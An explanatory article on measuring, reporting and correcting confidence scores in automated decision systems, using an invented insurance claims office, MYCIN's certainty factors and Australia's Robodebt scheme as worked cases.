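# How to report, check and oversee confidence when language models take part in automated decisions

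## What does a confidence score on an automated decision claim?

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely settles decisions about cases, with or without a person reviewing them. Banks use such systems for loan applications and insurers use them for claims. Many of these systems attach a confidence score from 0 to 1 to each output. The score is presented as the probability that the output is correct, and staff rely on it to choose which cases to check by hand. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example in which control should pass to a doctor when a diagnostic network has low confidence. This works only if the score is low when the diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

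Take an invented claims office at a home insurer, where three components handle each claim.

A rules engine, which is software that applies fixed, written if-then rules, checks whether the policy covers the damage. The same inputs always give the same result, and the engine computes no probability at any step. If the policy was in force on the date of loss and lists the cause of damage, the engine outputs "covered", usually with the rule that applied.

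A classical model scores claims for fraud risk. "Classical model" here means a statistical or machine-learned model that scores a fixed set of outcomes, in this case "fraudulent" and "honest". It might give a typical claim a fraud score of 0.08.

A large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, reads the claimant's letter, fills in the date of loss and the cause of damage, and writes a short summary. Its possible outputs are not limited to a fixed list. Its confidence score may come from the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, from a figure it writes when prompted, or from how well its answers agree over repeated runs.

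The fraud score must be converted before it counts as a confidence score. The 0.08 is the probability of fraud, so if the office turns it into the output "honest", the probability that this output is correct is 0.92. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses the same step to reduce a problem with many possible answers to a problem with two, by keeping the top answer and its probability and recording only whether the answer was right. The same method works for a date that a language model extracts from a letter.

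The scope of each score also matters. The rules engine takes its date of loss from the language model. If that date is wrong, the engine can apply its rule correctly and still reject a valid claim. A score of 1.0 on the rule check would then be accurate for that step, but wrong if read as confidence in the decision.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking ability

To check a confidence score, the office needs a correctness label for each output, which is a later judgment of whether the output was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures require only a score and a label. Some labels are harder to get than others. A claims handler can check a date against the letter in seconds, but a fraud label may require months of investigation, and claims that nobody investigates never get one. For a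 summary, two handlers may disagree about what "correct" means.

With scores and labels in hand, the office can ask about three properties. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and it ignores the scores. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the outputs given 0.9, about 90% are correct. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

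Ranking ability is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Kumar and colleagues imagine a set of pictures, half cats and half dogs, and a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling cats from dogs. Conversely, a model that gives 0.6 to every correct output and 0.4 to every wrong one ranks its outputs perfectly but is badly calibrated.

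Calibration describes a population of cases. Suppose the invented office checks the model's outputs for 100 letters, each with a score of 0.70, and finds 70 of them correct, so the score matches the frequency exactly. Of these letters, 60 were typed and 40 handwritten, and the model was right on 54 of the typed ones (90%) and 16 of the handwritten ones (40%). The score is calibrated over all 100 letters, but it is too low for the typed letters and too high for the handwritten ones.

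Splitting the cases into finer groups does not solve this problem. Hu (2024) observes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a paper on the fairness of risk scores, that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group. If a predictor is imperfect, the cases it gets wrong can be put in a group of their own, where the scores will not match the outcomes. Hu connects this to the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. A single letter can belong to the groups of handwritten letters, letters about storm damage and letters from first-time claimants. Each group may have its own frequency of correct outputs, and calibration over the whole population gives no reason to prefer one group's frequency over another's.

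A score of 0.70 on one letter therefore means only that, in the population the office tested, about 70% of the outputs with that score were right. The score does not show whether this letter resembles that population in the ways that matter.

### Three measures on one set of outputs

Suppose the office has labelled 300 dates that the language model extracted. The model gave 200 of them a score of 0.95, and 180 of these were correct. It gave the other 100 a score of 0.70, and 70 of these were correct. Overall accuracy is 250 out of 300, or 83.3%. The office and all these figures are invented.

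A reliability diagram plots these results with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal. The first group, at (0.95, 0.90), is slightly below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The second, at (0.70, 0.70), is on it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so the counts belong next to it.

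The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts outputs into $M$ groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $N$ outputs:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example this is (200/300) × 0.05 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.033.

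The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A correct output with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sum over all 300 outputs is 39.5, and dividing it by 300 gives a score of 0.132.

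AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

There are 250 × 50 = 12,500 such pairs. The correct output has the higher score in 5,400 of them and ties in 5,700. Counting each tie as half gives 8,250 / 12,500 = 0.66. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate correct outputs from incorrect ones at all, and 1 means they separate them completely.

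The table compares this system with three others that produce the same 300 dates and differ only in the scores they attach.

| Scores attached to the same 300 outputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 200 outputs, 0.70 for 100 | 0.033 | 0.132 | 0.66 |
| The same, with 0.95 lowered to 0.90 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.66 |
| 0.833 for every output | 0 | 0.139 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every correct output, 0.4 for every wrong one | 0.4 | 0.160 | 1 |

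The system that outputs 0.833 every time has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help a handler find the 50 errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy drives ECE towards zero. AUROC is the same for the first and second rows because it depends only on the order of the scores. Yet a reader of the first system's scores would expect 10 errors among the 200 outputs at 0.95, and there are 20.

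The Brier score responds to both calibration and ranking, which makes it the best single summary of the three, but it still misleads in some cases. Lowering the top group's score from 0.95 to 0.90 raises its expected errors from 10 to 20, the number that occurred, yet the Brier score moves only from 0.132 to 0.130. The Brier score also ranks the last system worst, although an office that sent every output scored 0.4 to a handler would catch all 50 errors without checking any correct outputs. No single measure is enough, so an evaluation has to report accuracy, a measure of calibration and a measure of ranking ability.

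### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score because forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the way their employer graded them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he called this "playing the system" and looked for a scoring method that would give forecasters nothing to gain from it.

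The algebra is brief. Suppose that an output is correct with probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report $p$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$. If $q = 0.7$, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

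Other reasonable-looking grades lack this property. If the grade is the distance between report and outcome, without the square, then with $q = 0.7$ its expected value is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so exaggerating gives the better (lower) score. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) adds that such rules encourage careful assessments as well as honest ones. The choice of grade also matters for software, because developers select and tune models by their scores and will end up favouring models that exaggerate if the grade rewards exaggeration.

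Brier's illustration used ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten days, and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who forecast 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his values are double those of the formula above.) He also saw that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives values near 0 or 1.

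Waghmare and Ziegel remark that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so a proper rule alone cannot settle which system is better. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ for a correct output and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. If 0.95 is replaced with 0.99 in the first system of the invented example, its Brier score becomes 0.135, still better than the constant system's 0.139, but its logarithmic score becomes 0.52, clearly worse than the constant system's 0.45. An office might prefer the Brier ranking if it can absorb an occasional confident error, but should take the logarithmic ranking seriously if it cannot.

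### How far a measured calibration error can be trusted

ECE is the most widely used measure of calibration, and the value an office computes can differ from the true one for several reasons.

Small samples inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated system will rarely be right on exactly 70 of 100 outputs scored 0.70. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, these chance gaps add up instead of averaging out. On a test of 300 outputs, a perfectly calibrated system with the same two scores as the invented one would have an average ECE of about 0.02, so the measured 0.033 should be compared with 0.02 rather than zero.

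Roelofs, Cain and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They drew scores that resembled those of an image classifier, generated outcomes so that the scores were perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE on 200 cases with 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. They found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also affected the choice among recalibration methods, which fit a function on labelled cases to turn raw scores into better calibrated ones. Choosing by ECE led to the best method for only three of ten models. Choosing by their own estimator, which puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and sets the number of bins from the data, led to the best method for seven.

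Wide bins have the opposite effect. They can lower the ECE because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside them. If 80 of the 100 outputs at 0.70 in the invented example were correct, the system would be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70. With a bin for each score, the ECE would be 0.067. With all 300 outputs in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 86.7%, so the ECE would be zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this effect and sampling error as the two weaknesses of the binned estimate. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but cannot raise it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 15 bins gave one recalibrated model an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

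Choosing the number of bins is therefore a trade-off, because miscalibration can average out if there are too few bins, and each bin holds too few cases to reveal it if there are too many. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a related problem, forecasts of a continuous quantity such as the cost of a repair. In an example with 5,000 test cases, Kipnis calculates that a tester could use up to 303 bins before the risk of a wrong verdict exceeded the chosen limit.

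*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that applies when scores vary continuously. Whatever bins are chosen, no method can estimate expected calibration error (ECE) accurately for every possible distribution of cases, however many cases the tester collects. Accurate estimation requires some assumption, for instance that the true frequency changes smoothly with the score. The paper proposes an alternative without bins, which sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, and averages the products of neighbouring differences. The products average to zero when the system is calibrated. When it is overconfident, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive on average.

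Language models that write out their confidence raise a different problem because they use only a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a confidence from 0 to 100, and three values made up 85% of its replies. For the same answers and scores on one set of multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with 10 bins of equal count. An ECE reported without its bins and sample size is therefore hard to compare with another. When scores cluster like this, a report can give the model's accuracy at a single score, which needs no bins. Across three sets of questions, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a confidence of 95.

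Wrong labels distort all of these measures. Suppose that 95% of the 200 outputs scored at 0.95 in the invented office really are correct, and that the handler who labels them mislabels one in twenty at random. The handler will mark about 90.5% as correct. Labelling errors alone would then produce almost all of the overconfidence in the original example. Before an office corrects a model's scores, it should have a second handler label a sample of the same outputs.

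### Ambiguous cases and missing knowledge

Two letters can receive the same score of 0.5 for different reasons. In one, the claimant writes that a pipe burst "last weekend", but the policy began on the Sunday, so it is unclear from the letter whether the damage came before or after. In the other, the claimant gives the exact date but uses a regional word for the broken part that was rare in the model's training text. A handler from that region would easily understand it.

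Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) traces aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the data, such as ambiguous inputs or conflicting annotations, and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model can reduce. A fair coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, also used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), because no further training will improve on a forecast of 50%.

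Confidence is harder to score when a model generates text. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may have the right answer and still produce several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased in many ways. For example, "3 March" and "the third of March" are the same date. A method that treats all variation in wording as uncertainty will give such an answer too low a confidence score.

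Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat both kinds of uncertainty alike, although each kind needs a different remedy. They recommend that a model abstain when the input is ambiguous, and that developers add retrieval (looking up relevant documents) or further training when the model lacks knowledge. In the claims office, a larger model would not make the letter about last weekend any less ambiguous, but a glossary of building terms might resolve the uncertainty about the other letter.

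The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than these examples suggest. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* says they are hard to separate fully, and treats ambiguity as negligible because its test questions are carefully prepared. Letters from claimants are not. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, whose output also varies with the wording of the prompt. Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" also depends on what the office is willing to do. Nothing in the first letter settles the date, but a phone call to the claimant would. Both letters score 0.5, so a handler has to read them to learn which one needs the call.

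## What can a rules engine say about its own certainty?

When the rules engine in the invented claims office accepts a claim, its log might read "covered, rule 14, confidence 1.0". Rule 14 covers water damage if the policy was in force on the date of loss and lists the cause. The 1.0 means only that the recorded facts met these conditions, and does not show whether the insurer owes the money.

Suppose the engine reports a confidence of 1.0 on every decision and 4% of its decisions are wrong. The ECE and the Brier score then both equal the error rate of 0.04, AUROC is 0.5, and the logarithmic score is infinite. The office would learn nothing from the confidence scores that it could not learn by counting the errors.

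### How a correctly applied rule gives a wrong decision

The facts the engine receives may be false. A claimant writes on 3 May about a pipe that burst on 28 April, and the language model enters 3 May as the date of loss. The policy began on 1 May, so the engine outputs "covered" for damage that happened before then. In the invented test described earlier, the model got 250 of 300 dates right, but the engine would log a confidence of 1.0 for all 300.

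The rule may misstate the policy. Suppose the policy gives customers 30 days' grace after a missed payment, but the programmer wrote a rule that ends cover on the day of the missed payment. The engine then rejects every claim within the grace period. Misread dates are scattered across claims, whereas this error affects every customer in the same position until somebody changes the rule.

The case may also be one that nobody foresaw. For example, a delivery drone falls through a roof, and the insurer's rule on impact damage lists only vehicles, aircraft and animals. "Drone" matches nothing on the list, so the engine returns its default output, "not covered", even though nobody at the insurer decided to exclude drones.

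Running the software again won't reveal any of these errors. To find them, someone has to compare the facts with the letter, compare the rule with the policy wording, or notice a gap in the rules.

### Certainty factors in MYCIN

Early designers of rule-based systems knew that many useful rules hold only some of the time, and tried to attach numbers to those rules. The best-known attempt was in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published its method, the certainty factor, in 1975, and it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

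One MYCIN-style rule treats the fact that an organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps as evidence for *Staphylococcus*. Physicians estimated how strongly each piece of evidence tended to prove or disprove a hypothesis, as Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) explains. The model defined two quantities for this. The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and the measure of disbelief (MD) is the share of the existing belief that it removes. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

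$$\mathrm{MB} = \frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H)}{1-P(H)} \;\text{ if } E \text{ raises the probability of } H, \qquad \mathrm{MD} = \frac{P(H)-P(H\mid E)}{P(H)} \;\text{ if } E \text{ lowers it.}$$

Each is zero otherwise, and the certainty factor is CF = MB − MD, which runs from −1 to 1. When two rules support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them as

$$\mathrm{CF} = \mathrm{CF}_1 + \mathrm{CF}_2\,(1-\mathrm{CF}_1).$$

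Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8, because the second rule removes half of the 0.4 that the first one left.

The 0.8 measures a change in belief without recording where the belief started, so it can't be read as a confidence score. David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) also showed that MYCIN's rule for combining factors is inconsistent with their definition. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. By the definition, the final probability is 0.41 if the favourable evidence comes first and 0.76 if it comes second. MYCIN's combining formulas give the same result in either order, as they should, since the order in which a doctor reads two test results should make no difference.

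Heckerman therefore worked backwards and asked what a certainty factor would have to be for the combining rule to be valid. The answer is a function of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

$$\lambda = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}, \qquad \mathrm{CF} = 1-\frac{1}{\lambda} \;\text{ for supporting evidence.}$$

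A factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. The product of the ratios is 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8. MYCIN's rule is thus Bayes' theorem in another notation. A combined factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by five, which raises its probability from 50% to 83%, or from 1% to less than 5%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose the claims office gives a factor of 0.6 to a claimant's mention of a storm and 0.5 to a mention of it on the repairer's invoice. If the repairer copied the cause from the claimant's letter, the invoice adds no evidence and the factor should stay at 0.6, but the formula still raises it to 0.8. Heckerman's later review, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports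 of thousands of deaths at Chernobyl that all came from a single source. The review adds that the independence conditions are essentially impossible to meet when there are more than two competing hypotheses.

Heckerman traced the problem to treating uncertain rules like logical ones. Parallel lines never meet, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. A burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but much weaker evidence once we hear on the radio about an earthquake that could have set it off. A rule that links only "alarm" to "burglary" cannot take the earthquake into account.

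Shortliffe and Buchanan's defence was that MYCIN performed as well as human experts. That is a good reason to trust its recommendations, but a system can pick the right diagnosis even if its numbers are not probabilities. Certainty factors were replaced by belief networks. A belief network is a graph whose arrows show which facts directly influence which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each fact. Shortliffe came to support the change, and he and Heckerman argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that the networks overcome many of the older model's limitations. A belief network's output is a probability, so an office can check its calibration against correctness labels. An office whose old engine still produces certainty factors should not log them as confidence scores.

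### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It used no uncertain rules. The royal commission that investigated it called the automation "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system calculated debts. It took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the person was asked to explain. If they did not disprove the difference, the system treated it as undeclared income and raised a debt.

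A hypothetical student earns A$13,000 in a job that lasts half the year, then spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit and correctly reports earning nothing. Averaging the income over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit and issues a demand for A$2,600. The arithmetic is correct, but the student owes nothing because they had no earnings in those fortnights.

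The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act tied benefits to what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Averaging was not always wrong. Officers had earlier used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the income was steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), but Robodebt dropped that condition.

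All three sources of error were present. The fortnightly incomes could be wrong even when the yearly totals they were derived from were correct, and faulty matching of employers' names sometimes counted the same earnings twice. The rule contradicted the Act. The design also did not allow for former recipients who had moved and never saw the letter, so it treated their silence as a failure to explain.

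The royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), shows the scale of Robodebt. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's final cost at A$565 million.

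The department had evidence of the error before the launch. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed, as the Attorney-General's Department notes. That figure counts differences of any size, but it should have stopped the project. That year, government lawyers also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman reported that year that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", and a log entry of 1.0 means "accurate" only in the same limited sense.

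Many people with wrong debts never disputed them, so disputes were an unreliable measure of how many debts were wrong. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others went online and confirmed the yearly figure, which was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. A debt could therefore be wrong even if the recipient had stayed silent or confirmed the figure, and neither response was evidence that it was right.

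Appeals gave a much clearer warning. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the scheme in March 2017. A minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* counts 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging and 114 in which it accepted it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the commission found the 114 decisions were made without considering the relevant law. On these figures, the department lost about four in five of the cases that turned on averaging. It corrected the individual debts, appealed none of the rulings and kept the averaging rule. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling and that her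 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

In a 2018 draft, external lawyers advised against averaging, but the government never had the advice finalized. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone that November.

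### What an office can measure instead

An office can start by checking its inputs, comparing a sample of recorded facts with the original documents. Suppose the language model in the invented office gets 83% of dates and 95% of causes right. Both facts are then right in 78% to 83% of claims, depending on how often the two errors occur in the same letter. The accuracy of the decisions can differ from this, because a date that is wrong by two days changes the outcome only if the policy started or ended between the recorded date and the true one.

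The office can also count the cases that fall outside its rules. This requires a separate output, "no rule applies", so that the drone claim goes to a handler instead of being counted as a rejection. A rising share of such cases suggests that the rules are out of date. The count misses unforeseen cases that happen to satisfy a rule written for something else.

The overturn rate on appeal takes little effort to collect but is easy to misread. Suppose the office rejects 2,000 claims in a year, 40 claimants appeal, and 20 of them win. The overturn rate is 50%, but the successful appeals are only 1% of all rejections. If the appeal decisions are right, the true error rate among rejections could be anywhere between 1% and 99%, because nobody has examined the other 1,960. Claimants also don't appeal when the office pays them by mistake. Carney calculated in a comment for the University of Sydney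 (2023) that the tribunal dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts raised under Robodebt. Appeals are most useful for the reasons given in the decisions, since a single ruling that a rule is unlawful applies to every case in which the rule was used. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials, and also wanted agencies to open their business rules to independent experts.

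Only a random audit estimates the error rate over all decisions. The office draws cases at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and an experienced handler decides each one from scratch using the letter and the policy wording. A handler who starts from the facts in the engine's log will repeat any error in them. Offices may need to run these audits on their own initiative. US guidance on bank models, for example, excludes rule-based software.

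An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits find no error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the office finds no errors in 300 audited decisions, it can use the rule of three to put the error rate below about 1% (3/300) with 95% confidence. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 audited decisions without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 cases.

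The limit assumes that the handler catches every error. If handlers miss one error in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. It also applies only to the whole population the office sampled. If just 40 of the 300 claims involved flooding, the error rate on flood claims could still be about 7%. A faulty rule fails in the same way each time, so it makes sense to audit each important rule separately, and a small sample is enough to expose a bad one. If 95% of averaged debts were wrong, the chance that three drawn at random would all be right is 1 in 8,000.

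A rules engine has the advantage that its log shows which rule decided each case, so when an audit finds a faulty rule, the office can find and reopen every decision that rule produced. Instead of "confidence 1.0", the log could also show the rule's latest audit result, such as "rule 14: 300 decisions audited, no errors, error rate below 1%".

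## How are the scores of classical models calibrated?

The fraud model in the invented claims office gives different scores to different claims, so the office can compare each score with how often claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent. The two often differ at first, because a model can separate fraudulent claims from legitimate ones without its scores being probabilities.

Some models never compute a probability. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two outcomes and scores each case by its distance from that boundary. A naive Bayes model does output a probability, but it treats every piece of evidence as independent. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) notes that this pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose two facts about a claim would each multiply the odds of fraud by five on their own, but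 the second only repeats the first. If the odds start even, the correct probability of fraud is 0.83, but the model multiplies the odds by 25 and outputs 0.96.

Developers also distort scores deliberately, by changing how much each case counts in training. Because fraud is rare, they often give fraudulent cases extra weight so that the model does not label every claim honest. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and each one counts 49 times, the model in effect learns from data in which half of all claims are fraudulent. A claim with a true fraud probability of 0.08 then gets a score of about 0.81. The model may still rank claims as well as before, but that score is far too high.

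### Fitting a correction

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adds a function that converts its raw scores. The office needs three separate sets of cases to train the model, fit the function, and measure the result. If it fitted the function on the training cases, it would miss much of the miscalibration, because the model was trained on those outcomes and its scores look better there than on new claims. Fitting the function requires only scores and labels, so the office can also recalibrate a model that it bought and cannot inspect.

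The claims used to fit the correction should be a random sample. If investigators choose claims that look suspicious to them, fraud will be more common among those claims than among all claims with the same score, and the corrected scores will be too high.

The office can't train the model on labelled cases that it sets aside to fit the calibration function. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reduces this loss of training data with cross-validation. It splits the data into eight parts, trains eight models that each leave out a different part, and fits the calibration function on each model's scores for the part it was not trained on.

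### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on the logit, the logarithm of the odds. A probability $p$ has the logit $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the function $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ turns a logit back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number, the temperature $T$:

$$q = \sigma(z/T).$$

A neural network usually computes one logit for each outcome, and with two outcomes the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.5 and lowers the confidence to 0.82. Temperatures below 1 raise the confidence. The developer picks the temperature that gives the best logarithmic score on the held-out cases.

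Guo and colleagues applied this to a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, and its ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Accuracy did not change, because the division does not affect which outcome has the highest logit.

With two outcomes, however, no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so temperature scaling cannot bring the inflated fraud score of 0.81 anywhere near 0.08. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines, adds a shift:

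$$q = \sigma(az + b).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. For the overweighted fraud model, setting $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 49 \approx -3.9$ turns a score of 0.81 back into 0.08.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome. Platt scaling roughly halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models but slightly harmed models that were already well calibrated.

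### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the distortion has a particular S-shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the raw score rises. It starts with the observed frequencies in order of score. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their average frequency, a procedure called pooling adjacent violators. The table shows this on 500 invented claims, 100 at each raw score.

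| Raw score | Fraudulent claims out of 100 | After one merger | After two mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fraud frequency drops from 10% to 6% between the scores of 0.3 and 0.5, so these groups merge at 8%. The next group, at 5%, is below 8%, so it joins them, which gives 21 frauds in 300 claims, or 7%. A new claim with a raw score of 0.9 gets a corrected score of 0.30.

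This flexibility requires enough data. With 100 claims per group and a true rate of 7%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere from 4% to 10%, so the three merged groups may have different true rates. Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, quotes Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's finding that isotonic regression overfits more easily and does worse than Platt scaling when data are scarce.

Isotonic regression can also output exactly zero. If none of the 100 claims at 0.1 had been fraudulent, every later claim with that score would get a fraud probability of 0, even though the true rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three. The first fraudulent claim among them would make the logarithmic score infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* reports that isotonic regression gets very bad logarithmic scores for this reason.

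### Which method works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. On problems with two outcomes, smooth functions related to Platt scaling did best on average and generally beat isotonic regression and methods that sort scores into bins. Platt scaling was among the three best methods when fitted to logits, but it worsened results for classical models when applied directly to probabilities.

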